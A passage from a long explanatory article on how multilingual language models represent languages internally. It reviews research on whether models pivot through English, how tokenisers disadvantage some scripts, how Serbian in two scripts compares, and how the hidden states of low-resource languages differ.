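The result also depended on the type of word. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles rarely did. In one French sentence, for example, Llama's intermediate layers showed English equivalents of "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not of "du" or "le". This is evidence against the idea that the model composes a complete English sentence and then translates it.

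Schut and colleagues also tested whether English affects the output, using steering vectors for 72 words, such as "animal". They computed each vector separately from English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin sentences, then added it while the model wrote in one of these languages. A trial succeeded if the output was coherent and contained the intended word. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that vectors from every language would work equally well if the concept space were truly universal.

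Another possible explanation is that a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more precisely, so English examples give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. Consistent with this, the vectors for the same word in different languages had a relatively high cosine similarity, although part of each vector was specific to its language. The experiment therefore shows that English has an advantage, without establishing that the model selects words in English.

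Another of their experiments supports a partly shared space. Suppose the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language of the question. Mixing the Dutch and English states in proportions α and 1 − α then gives:

α(Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − α)(Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + α · Dutch + (1 − α) · English

The part for Ottawa stays the same as α varies, and only the language changes. When Schut and colleagues ran the models onward from mixed states like these, accuracy was generally between that of the two languages. The models tended to answer in English, which the researchers take as further evidence of an English-centred space.

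### Changing the concept and the language separately

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it will use to express it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 2 in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* and developed the method further in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). In one experiment, they gave the model one prompt to translate a German word into Italian and another to translate a French word with a different meaning into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second and looked at the output.

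Suppose the German word means "book" and the French word means "lemon". There are four possible results:

| Output | What the patch changed |
|---|---|
| "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| "Lemon" in Italian | Only the language |
| "Book" in Chinese | Only the concept |
| "Book" in Italian | Both |

The researchers repeated the test at each layer with 200 pairs of prompts and found that the patch could change the concept and the language separately. This would be impossible if the hidden state encoded the answer only as a complete word in one language. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that form and meaning are partly separable in hidden states. According to Schut and colleagues, the work also shows that the model identifies the target language in its early layers.

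As a further check, Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden state into a prompt where the model only had to repeat a word, to find the layer at which the concept became readable. The results agreed with those of the first experiment.

Patching gives stronger evidence for separate representations than the logit lens can, because it changes the model's output. But it doesn't rule out every role for English. A model could encode the concept in an English-like form and store "answer in Chinese" separately, and a patch could still change one without the other.

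Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examined the circuits, or connected internal components, that the model uses to complete "the opposite of small" in several languages. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that multilingual models have shared circuits but often use English as their default internal representation.

Using the logit lens, Tamo and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B had a bias towards English in the early and middle layers and shifted to the language of the prompt in the final ones. BLOOM 7.1B had no such bias. Qwen's accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 60.5% when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, compared with 51.8% when both were in the same language. However, the share of answers in the intended language fell from 45% to 8%.

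Training only the final layers, which contain 3% to 5% of the parameters, then raised the share of answers in the intended language from under 20% to over 98%, with no loss of accuracy. This shows that changing the final layers is enough to control the output language. The fault may still lie in earlier layers, since training can teach late layers to compensate for earlier problems.

### Three readings of the same hidden states

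Much of the evidence for an English pivot came from the logit lens, so Bayazit and colleagues tested whether other methods give the same result by comparing three methods on the same hidden states.

- **The raw logit lens** applies the model's output layer directly.
- **The tuned lens** first applies its correction, Ah + b, which researchers train to make the result resemble the final hidden state.
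- **The Gaussian mixture probe** doesn't use the output layer. For each language and layer, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the hidden states from up to 100 examples. It then estimates which language a new hidden state h most resembles:

P(language k | h) = N_k(h) / (N_1(h) + N_2(h) + … + N_n(h))

N_k(h) is the density of language k's distribution at h. Using the probe is similar to finding the nearest language centroid, but the probe also accounts for how widely each language's hidden states are spread.

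The study covered 12 models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages. The researchers ranked the models by their accuracy on INCLUDE, a multilingual question-answering test. Llama 2 scored 28%, Llama 3.1 scored 49%, and Apertus, an open model trained for many languages, scored 53%.

They first repeated the kind of word tests Wendler and colleagues used. When translating between two languages other than English, Llama 2 often kept a high probability on the English word. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, where the probability of the target-language word also rose earlier.

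Next they used INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English, which have no fixed list of possible answers. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and had a classifier identify their language. The methods gave clearly different results:

| Method | Result in the later layers |
|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Much more English |
| Tuned lens | Mostly the language of the prompt |
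| Gaussian mixture probe | More of the prompt's language and less English than the raw lens |

The raw lens and the Gaussian mixture probe differed most between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The difference was especially clear in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, both methods detected little English in the late layers.

The "flower" example shows how both results can be correct. The concept state was on the Chinese side of the language axis, so a probe of its location could identify it as Chinese, even though the logit lens would still rank "flower" first.

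None of the three methods gives a definitive answer. The tuned lens can hide a detour through English because its training rewards turning an intermediate English state into the final Chinese word, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The Gaussian mixture probe learns from hidden states labelled by input language, so it may detect traces of the prompt's language or script in a state that also encodes an English word.

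The Gaussian mixture probe also gave different patterns in different models. When it favoured a language other than the prompt's, that language was sometimes English in Llama 2 but almost never in Apertus. Aya 23 showed a temporary rise in English. In OLMo 2, an open model trained mostly on English, the probe assigned hidden states to a single language with high confidence in nearly every layer. A model's multilingual ability alone therefore doesn't predict the pattern.

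The methods also disagreed throughout training. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten checkpoints each of OLMo 2 and Apertus, taken between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo 2, the Gaussian mixture probe gave confident results from the earliest checkpoint, while readings through the output layer became confident over the first 20% to 30% of training. In Apertus, the results of both methods changed sharply between 20% and 40% of training. Further training to follow instructions produced little systematic shift towards English, and the subject of the questions also made little difference.

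### Which claims survive?

The claim that English words become readable before the answer in English-heavy models still holds, but only as a description of what the logit lens shows. Bayazit and colleagues reproduced this result in Llama 2. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning models' internal predictions developed similarly across languages and broadly aligned with English.

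The effect of the training mixture has broader support from the Japanese models, the comparison of Aya with Gemma, and the low English readings in Apertus, though the models also differ in size and design. Not every multilingual model therefore needs English as a pivot.

The claim that models literally translate into English has the least support. If it were true, the middle layers would contain English words, but the logit lens can't distinguish an English word from a concept that lies near one. English articles and prepositions are also absent from the middle layers of Llama and Aya, which counts against the claim.

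A partly shared concept space best explains the results, since the patching experiments support it without relying on any of the three methods that disagreed. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* also reports that models develop a small core of parameters that isn't specific to any language. How close this space is to English is uncertain, because the answer depends on the method and the model.

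These conclusions mostly concern languages with plenty of text. Bayazit and colleagues left out very low-resource languages, and Estonian is the only language Wendler and colleagues describe as low-resource. In translation, English words appeared in Llama 2 7B's layers before Estonian ones. The model failed every Estonian cloze prompt, although its intermediate layers sometimes gave a small probability to the English version of the correct word.

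## How do script and tokenisation affect a language's representation?

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build it before they train the model, and it then stays fixed. A language can therefore be at a disadvantage before the model has learned anything about it. The same language can also get very different tokens when it is written in two scripts.

### How a tokeniser is built

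Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, describes byte pair encoding as the most widely used method. It builds a vocabulary from a sample of text:

1. Start with single characters or bytes as the tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the sample.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "dog" 50 times, "dot" 20 times, and "ajá", the Yoruba word for "dog", twice. The pair "d" and "o" occurs 70 times, so "do" becomes the first new token. The next two merges produce "dog" and then "dot". If the developer stops there, "dog" is one token and "ajá" is still three characters. Merging depends only on frequency, so a tokeniser built mostly from English text has tokens for many whole English words but only for fragments of words from rare languages.

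A tokeniser can split even a single character of a rare script into several tokens. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, because bytes can encode any character. In the common UTF-8 format, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two and a Burmese character takes three. If the tokeniser never merges the Burmese character's bytes, that character takes three tokens.

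Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, give an example from Shan, a language of Myanmar. GPT-4's tokeniser splits one Shan word for "you", which consists of a consonant and three marks, into nine tokens, while the English word is a single token. The sample of text used to build a tokeniser can also result in an obscure string getting its own token while a common character is split. GPT-2 has a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which probably came from an online shop's software, but needs three for 言, the common Japanese character for "say".

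### Token counts across languages

Petrov and colleagues compared tokenisers on 2,000 FLORES sentences in 200 languages. For each language, they divided the length of the text by its length in English. These are the ratios for Tumbuka, a Bantu language in Latin script, and for Shan, which has its own version of the Burmese script:

| Length measured in | English | Tumbuka | Shan |
|---|---|---|---|
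| Characters | 1 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Bytes | 1 | 1.32 | 3.94 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 1 | 2.78 | 18.76 |
| GPT-4 tokens | 1 | 2.57 | 15.05 |

At GPT-4's rates, a sentence with 20 tokens in English would have about 51 in Tumbuka and 300 in Shan.

The table also helps separate the causes. The Tumbuka text is only about 30% longer than the English in bytes, but each token covers about half as many bytes. The Shan text takes nearly four times as many bytes as the English, and each token covers about a quarter as many. This fits the finding of *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) that unequal amounts of data are only part of the cause. The rest comes from the languages themselves or from how Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, represents them.

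GPT-4's tokeniser is now mainly of historical interest. For Gemma 3, a model family from 2025, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, counted the tokens in 300 FLORES sentences:

| | English | Russian | Serbian (Latin) | Serbian (Cyrillic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sentence | 26.3 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Tokens per word | 1.24 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.26 |

Serbian in Cyrillic needs 1.7 times as many tokens as English. For Bulgarian, a related language that also uses Cyrillic, the ratio with GPT-4's tokeniser was 2.6. The gap may therefore have narrowed for languages like these, but Serbian has far more text online than Tumbuka or Shan, so we can't infer from it what has happened to the largest gaps. Developers can also reduce the gaps deliberately. The tokeniser of NLLB, a translation model trained on all 200 languages, uses only 1.94 times as many tokens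 for Shan as for English.

### What fragmentation does inside the model

If a word is a single token, the token's vector can encode the word's meaning before the first layer. If the word is split into several tokens, no single one identifies it, so attention has to bring information from the earlier tokens to the last one, which is the first position where the whole word is available. This probably takes up some of the early layers, which could otherwise start combining the word with the rest of the sentence.

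The pieces' vectors may also be less useful. Training adjusts a token's input vector mainly when that token appears in the text, so a rare token may keep a vector close to its random starting point. Single bytes and very short pieces may appear often, but in so many unrelated words that their vectors contain little information about any one word.

Meister cites several experiments on the effects of tokenisation. In one, giving a string its own token instead of splitting it into two raised the probability the model assigned to it by up to 17 times. In another, replacing a multilingual tokeniser with one built for a single language improved results in nearly all the languages and tasks. The choice of tokeniser affected results about as much as the language's share of the training text did.

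However, the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to performance. Meister also cites work in which tokens per word did not reliably predict a model's results, and minimising the total number of tokens did not reliably improve them. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* reports that models benefit less from examples in the prompt when a language is heavily fragmented. Such languages often also have little training text, so fragmentation may not be the cause.

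### Adding tokens for a new language

If poor tokens hold a language back, adding better ones should help. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (Zheng, 2026) tests this with multilingual BERT and seven languages it did not support. For each language, Zheng added between 21,000 and 26,000 tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model further on text from MADLAD-400.

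Each new token needs a starting vector. In one version of the experiment, these vectors were random. In the other, Zheng used a bilingual dictionary to estimate the similarity S between each new token y and the English tokens x in the model's vocabulary. The starting vector was a weighted average of the vectors e of the ten most similar English tokens:

e(y) = Σ exp(S(x, y) / 0.1) · e(x) / Σ exp(S(x, y) / 0.1)

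Under this formula, an English token with a similarity of 0.8 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.7. Ideally, a new token for the Maltese word for "dog" would start close to the English token "dog".

These are the F1 scores, as percentages, for labelling parts of speech:

| | Original model | New tokens, random start | New tokens, dictionary start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.02 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
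| Maltese | 23.8 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Manx | 31.4 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| Average of all seven | 21.1 | 53.6 | 54.2 |

Most of the improvement came without the dictionary. On a second task, finding names of people, places and organisations, the average rose from 22.6 to 41.0 with random vectors and to 43.6 with the dictionary. In part-of-speech labelling, the dictionary made results slightly worse for Amharic and Sinhala, perhaps because it had fewer than 1,000 entries for each. Manx improved greatly despite having only about 38,000 sentences of training text.

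The experiment can't show how much the new tokens contributed, because every model with the new tokens also had further training. Separating the two effects would require a model with the further training but the old vocabulary. Still, the original score for Amharic suggests the vocabulary was a serious obstacle. Multilingual BERT's tokeniser replaces any word it can't build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. If this happened to most Amharic words, the model could not tell them apart.

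### Serbian in two scripts

Tumbuka and Shan differ in vocabulary, grammar and amount of text as well as script. In Serbian, researchers can change the script alone, because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and a fixed mapping converts one into the other. For example, "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word for Belgrade, but their tokens are completely different.

In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) first tested this with 30 sentences and their paraphrases. Karne measured the overlap between the sparse autoencoder features active on two texts, calculated as in Brinkmann and colleagues' study of grammatical features. For the same sentence in both scripts, the overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest. For unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts, it fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The larger models therefore distinguished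 a change of script from a change of meaning more clearly.

The later study used 300 FLORES sentences in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Each had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and compared the features active at the last token. Karne estimated the effect of each property separately by comparing pairs that differed only in that property.

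The table gives the average overlap across all 62 layers. The last column shows how many features two sets of 22 would share at that overlap, because about 22 features were active per text in a middle layer.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
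| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script had a smaller effect than rewording the sentence. The Cyrillic sentences had 5.4 more tokens on average, but the difference in token count accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between scripts.

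The comparisons are imperfect. Translating a Serbian sentence into Russian changes the words as well as the language. Most of the sentences probably also end in a full stop, so the compared hidden states would belong to the same token in both scripts. This could raise the overlap, but it would do the same for unrelated sentences, which still share far fewer features.

The average also hides a change across layers. The overlap between the two scripts stayed high through most of the model and dropped sharply near the output. To see how this affected individual features, Karne selected those that were active on a sentence in both English and Russian and had an automatically generated label describing its content, such as "Olympic athletes". These are the shares of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the sentence:

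| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier. Karne chose features that were active on Russian, so unfamiliarity with Cyrillic letters can't be the whole explanation. Serbian Cyrillic may be rarer in the training text. Karne cites a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script.

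### Latin spellings in the late layers

Some models seem to pass through a Latin spelling before they write in another script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent romanisation. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word "porte" (door) into Hindi, the logit lens sometimes showed pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, between layers 20 and 29, before the Devanagari spelling appeared.

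The researchers then counted how often such pieces had a probability above 10% in Gemma 2 9B. They found them in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. Saji and colleagues describe the layers as intermediate, but they measured only the last ten. In most languages, the pieces appeared in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word and 20% for the last. The logit lens has the same weakness here as it does with English words.

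Activation patching gave stronger evidence that the model represents meaning similarly in both scripts. Saji and colleagues took hidden states for a Hindi word, written once in Devanagari and once in Latin letters, and copied them into a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a Malayalam word with a different meaning. The probabilities of the Italian answers were almost the same for both scripts, with a KL divergence below 0.01 (0 means identical). The model could therefore use the concept in the same way whichever script it came from.

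In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that control the output script. Attention heads are the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the activations of five heads from a run on a Hindi prompt in Devanagari into a run on the same prompt in Latin letters. Doing this at every step of the reply switched all the replies to Devanagari. The reverse switch worked for 77% of prompts. Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic could also change the script in most of the five other languages tested, including Russian.

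Gurgurov and colleagues argue that Latin script is the model's default. When they set the ten most influential heads to zero, 20% of replies to native-script prompts switched to Latin, and none switched from Latin to native script. The remaining 80% stayed in the native script, so other components must also help choose the script.

### How far does script alone move a text?

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to contradict the Serbian results. They used LAPE to find the neurons and sparse autoencoder features associated with each language, first in its native script and then in Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the native-script and romanised sets usually had an overlap below 0.3, and the romanised set had almost no overlap with the English one. Shuffling word order changed the sets less, with overlaps often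 above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

The two results concern different components. LAPE selects neurons and features that distinguish between languages, while Karne counted every feature active on a sentence, including those for its meaning. In the earlier example with "dog" and "cat", a new script could change the third number, which encodes the language, and leave the first two almost unchanged. Verma and colleagues also used less natural text. They romanised it with software, producing spellings that a model may rarely encounter, whereas Serbian speakers use both alphabets.

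Changing only the script of a text has little effect on how a model represents its meaning when the model knows both written forms well. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect was smaller than that of a paraphrase. Script has a much larger effect on the components that identify the language, and its effect grows towards the output, where the model has to choose the characters. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar trend in Llama 3.1 8B, where the cosine similarity between native-script and romanised sentences in Hindi and Arabic fell in the later layers.

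A change of script probably shifts a language's representation more when one written form is rare, as the results for Serbian Cyrillic suggest. Researchers can't use natural scripts to measure this shift for a form that is entirely new to the model, which is one reason they also train models on artificially altered scripts.

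## How do low-resource languages differ inside the model?

Language models usually do worse in low-resource languages than in English, but the gap doesn't depend only on the amount of training text. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers scored 0.077 lower on average when the evidence was not in English, and scores differed among languages with similar resources. On a comprehension test in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026), models did better in several Romance languages, including some with fewer resources, than in English.

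A model could handle a low-resource language poorly for several reasons. The language's hidden states could be too similar to each other for later layers to distinguish easily. They could be distinct but poorly aligned with those for English, so that the model can't apply what it learned from English text. Or the model could represent the meaning correctly but fail to produce the right words for it.

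### How spread out are the hidden states?

Meyer and Buys looked at the first possibility in nine open models, three each from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. For each of their 30 languages, they computed the average cosine similarity between tokens at layer l:

CosSim(l) = (1/N) · Σ cos(h_i, h_j)

Here h_i and h_j are the hidden states of two randomly chosen tokens in the same language, and N is the number of pairs. Meyer and Buys call a high value "representational degeneration" because the language's hidden states then occupy only a small part of the representation space.

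Their second measure, IsoScore, describes isotropy, which is how evenly the hidden states vary across all the available dimensions. It starts from a number δ, which is 0 if the variation is the same in every direction and 1 if it is all in one direction. With d dimensions, the score is:

IsoScore = ((d − δ²(d − √d))² − d) / (d(d − 1))

This gives 1 for perfectly even variation and 0 for variation along a single line. The two measures can disagree completely, as in these two imaginary languages with four tokens each:

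| | Hidden states | Average cosine similarity | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0), (9, 0) | 0.99 | 1 |
| Language B | (5, 0), (−5, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) | −0.33 | 0 |

The tokens of language A vary equally in both dimensions, but they are all far from the origin in the same direction. Their cosine similarity is high because their centroid is far from the origin, and subtracting the centroid would remove that similarity. High similarity within a low-resource language therefore doesn't prove that its tokens are hard to distinguish.

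Meyer and Buys then compared both measures with the amount of text in each language. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the results for the largest model in each family:

| Model | Cosine similarity, middle layer | Cosine similarity, final layer | IsoScore, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | −0.95 | 0.85 |
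| Qwen 3 8B | −0.89 | −0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.71 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In Llama, the ranking of languages by cosine similarity was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by amount of text. Languages with less text had more similar hidden states, which also varied less evenly. The final layer was the only one of the five reported layers where both correlations with the amount of text had the expected sign in all nine models. But they were weak in Gemma 3 12B, and with only 30 languages, a correlation of 0.25 could easily arise by chance. Three-quarters of the way through the same model, the correlation for cosine similarity was −0.81. A quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B, it was +0.80, meaning that low-resource languages had less similar hidden states there.

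The differences between languages were smaller in the model families with better multilingual abilities. Broader training data may explain this, but Gemma also has a larger vocabulary and normalises its hidden states differently. The study can't separate these effects.

Amharic did not fit the trend. It has a medium amount of text, but throughout the layers its geometry differed from that of other languages in its tier. Amharic is the only one of the 30 languages not written in Latin script, and it shares no tokens with the others. Meyer and Buys think this explains the difference, although one language isn't enough to confirm it. The overall trend remained among the 29 languages in Latin script.

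Data size also varies with geography in this sample. The 13 languages in the top two tiers all come from Europe or Turkey, and the 12 in the bottom two all come from Africa. The correlation between data size and geometry could partly reflect language family or token fragmentation, since randomly chosen tokens could be more alike when they are short pieces of words. Meyer and Buys claim only that the correlation is strong and consistent, not that data is the main cause.

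### Does spreading the hidden states out help?

If crowded hidden states cause poor performance, spreading them out should improve it. The similarity penalty already described for Qwen 3 8B was a test of this. Meyer and Buys applied it to the final layer of all nine models, in ten African languages, and compared it with ordinary further training. With the penalty, training minimised:

loss = prediction error + average cosine similarity between tokens

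They then measured performance with tests of sentence judgement, general knowledge and mathematics. The table shows changes from the original models, with scores in percentage points:

| Model | Similarity, ordinary training | Score, ordinary training | Similarity, with penalty | Score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.054 | +3.3 | −0.180 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.020 | +1.7 | −0.204 | +2.1 |
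| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.020 | +1.9 | −0.202 | +2.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −0.004 | +0.2 | −0.691 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | −0.105 | −0.3 | −0.620 | −0.2 |

The penalty greatly reduced the similarity between hidden states but never added more than 0.4 points to the gain from ordinary training. Similarity and performance can also change independently under ordinary training. Gemma 3 12B improved the most even though its hidden states became slightly more similar, while Qwen 3 1.7B got slightly worse as its hidden states spread out. A second penalty, which rewarded a higher IsoScore, worked no better than the first.

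Crowding in the final layer is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of poor performance in these languages. The experiment is less informative for the weaker models, because many of their scores were close to chance. On the sentence-judgement test, which has three possible answers, Qwen 3 8B scored between 32% and 35% in every version. The penalty had almost no effect on earlier layers, so crowding there could still matter.

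### Similar averages, different arrangements

*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sentences between languages instead of tokens within one language. Its low-resource languages were Aranese (a variety of Occitan spoken in Spain), Guarani (spoken mainly in Paraguay) and Jinghpaw (spoken mainly in Myanmar). It also included German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian.

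They first averaged the hidden states in each sentence and compared this average with that of its English translation. In the intermediate layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, the cosine similarity was close to 0.9 for every language, including the low-resource ones. This is consistent with Meyer and Buys's results, because a language's tokens can be crowded together while its sentence averages are close to the English ones.

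An average hides how the tokens are arranged around it, so Sakajo and colleagues also compared the arrangements:

1. At a given layer, measure the distance between every pair of tokens in a sentence.
2. Convert each distance into the strength of a link, 1 / (1 + distance).
3. Find the tree that connects all the tokens with the greatest total strength.
4. Count the fewest insertions and deletions needed to turn this tree into the one for the English translation, ignoring which words the tokens stand for. Divide by the number of tokens in the longer sentence.

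The result is the tree edit distance. Suppose a sentence has four tokens in each of two languages, with these hidden states:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | (10, −3) | (10, −1) | (10, 1) | (10, 3) |
| Second language | (10, 0) | (10, 2) | (12, −1) | (8, −1) |

Both sentences have an average vector of (10, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. But the tokens form a chain in the first language, while in the second, tokens 2, 3 and 4 all connect to token 1. Turning one tree into the other takes two deletions and two insertions, and dividing these four edits by the four tokens gives a distance of 1.

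In Gemma and Qwen, the trees for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were fairly close to the English ones, despite large differences in grammar and script. The three low-resource languages were further away, with Aranese the closest and Jinghpaw the furthest. This order matched how well Gemma translated them into English. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, was 16.4 for Aranese, 3.9 for Guarani and 1.2 for Jinghpaw. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was trained mainly on English, all the other languages were about equally far from English.

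Sakajo and colleagues conclude that the multilingual models organise familiar and unfamiliar languages differently, but differences in token counts could also explain much of the result. If a sentence has 20 tokens in English and 40 in Jinghpaw, turning the English tree into the Jinghpaw tree takes at least 20 insertions, so the distance between them is at least 0.5, however similar they are otherwise. The low-resource languages did need more tokens in the multilingual models, which are also the models that separated these languages from the others.

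A greater distance from English also isn't necessarily a problem. Sakajo and colleagues studied a version of Qwen 3 that other researchers had trained further on Japanese. It predicted Japanese text better than the original did, and its trees for Japanese sentences had changed, but they were no closer to the English ones.

### Is the correct translation the closest sentence?

A cosine similarity of 0.9 between translations is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated sentences are. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) found in *MEXA* that, for some languages, English sentences were about as similar to unrelated sentences as to their own translations. In the first Gemma 7B model, languages with high similarity between translations also tended to have high similarity between unrelated sentences (correlation 0.92).

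Their measure, MEXA, instead counts how often a sentence and its translation are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the set. For n sentences in two languages, let c_ij be the cosine similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in English:

MEXA = (number of sentences i for which c_ii is greater than every other c_ij and c_ji) / n

Here is an imaginary example with three sentences in Yoruba and English:

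| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba 1 | **0.92** | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Yoruba 2 | 0.90 | **0.91** | 0.86 |
| Yoruba 3 | 0.85 | 0.93 | **0.89** |

The bold values are the similarities between correct translations. The first, 0.92, counts as a match because it is the highest in both its row and its column. The second is the highest in its row but not in its column, because English 2 is closer to Yoruba 3, so it doesn't count. The third doesn't count either, because Yoruba 3 is closer to English 2 than to its own translation. The MEXA score is therefore 1/3, although the average similarity between translations is 0.91.

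MEXA can also detect shared meaning when two languages are far apart. In the earlier example, the English and Yoruba vectors for "dog" had a cosine similarity of −0.8. The similarity between "dog" in one language and "cat" in the other was even lower, at −0.9, so both words would count as matches and the MEXA score would be 1.

Kargaran and colleagues computed MEXA for nine models with 100 FLORES sentences and, separately, 103 Bible verses. They compared the scores with results on three multiple-choice tests, and the average correlation across languages was 0.90. Gemma 7B's results on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, had a correlation of 0.93 with MEXA and 0.77 with plain cosine similarity.

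High-resource languages had higher MEXA scores than low-resource ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, most languages formed separate groups at the input, mixed together in the middle layers and separated again at the output. The languages with the lowest MEXA scores, all with very little training text, stayed separate even in the middle layers. Low MEXA scores are stronger evidence of poor alignment than the tree distances, because they depend on whether sentences with the same meaning match.

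Poor alignment with English may not be the cause of low scores, since a lack of training text could cause both. Alignment also helps less if the model has little English ability to transfer. On FLORES, Llama 2 7B had a higher average MEXA alignment score than OLMo 1.7 7B (0.09 against 0.04), but it had lower average accuracy on Belebele outside English (30% against 36%). Its accuracy in English was also lower (48% against 77%).

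The link between MEXA and performance may also be weaker for writing than for reading. In all three tests, the model only had to choose an answer, and Kargaran and colleagues note that producing text in a language is generally harder than understanding it.

### Shared features in Tiny Aya

Poor alignment could mean that a model uses different features for low-resource languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026) gives a preliminary look at this in a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on layer 28 of 36 and recorded which features were active on about 1,000 FLORES sentences in each of 61 languages.

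The researchers classified about 76% of the 16,384 features as universal, meaning active across many languages and scripts. About 6% were specific to a script, only 1.4% were specific to a language, and the rest were mixed. The researchers didn't test whether the universal features have the same effect in each language.

The number of features active on an average token, which the researchers call activation density, varied a lot:

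| Language | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| Irish | 645 |
| Welsh | 398 |
| Yoruba | 218 |
| Polish | 215 |
| English | 143 |
| Hindi | 103 |
| Gujarati | 90 |

Density does not simply follow the amount of training text. Yoruba and Polish have almost the same density, although Polish has far more text online. Token fragmentation doesn't explain the differences well either, as its correlation with density was only −0.16. Counting features per character, however, moves Gujarati from last place to near the middle of the ranking. Irish is unusually high by either measure, and the researchers don't know why. The model may process Irish differently, or the sparse autoencoder may need many weak features to reconstruct the model's hidden states for Irish text.

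Irish also shows how density can distort other results. At first, Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 features the researchers classified as language-specific, because so many features are active on Irish text. After they weighted each language equally, only 226 language-specific features remained, 93 of them Irish.

The researchers also had the model write 30 answers to Thai prompts and found almost no relationship between how active its Thai features were and how good the answers were. One fluent answer described Ayutthaya, a former capital of Thailand, as an Indian television actress. With only 30 answers, the test could have missed a weak relationship.

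Cohere Labs lists several other limits. The study covers one layer and one autoencoder training run for each version of the model. More features were active than the autoencoder's training had aimed for, which may have inflated the share of universal features. Six African languages, including Hausa and Zulu, were missing from the autoencoders' training text, so the study is least reliable for some of the languages most relevant to the question.

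### Is the problem understanding or output?

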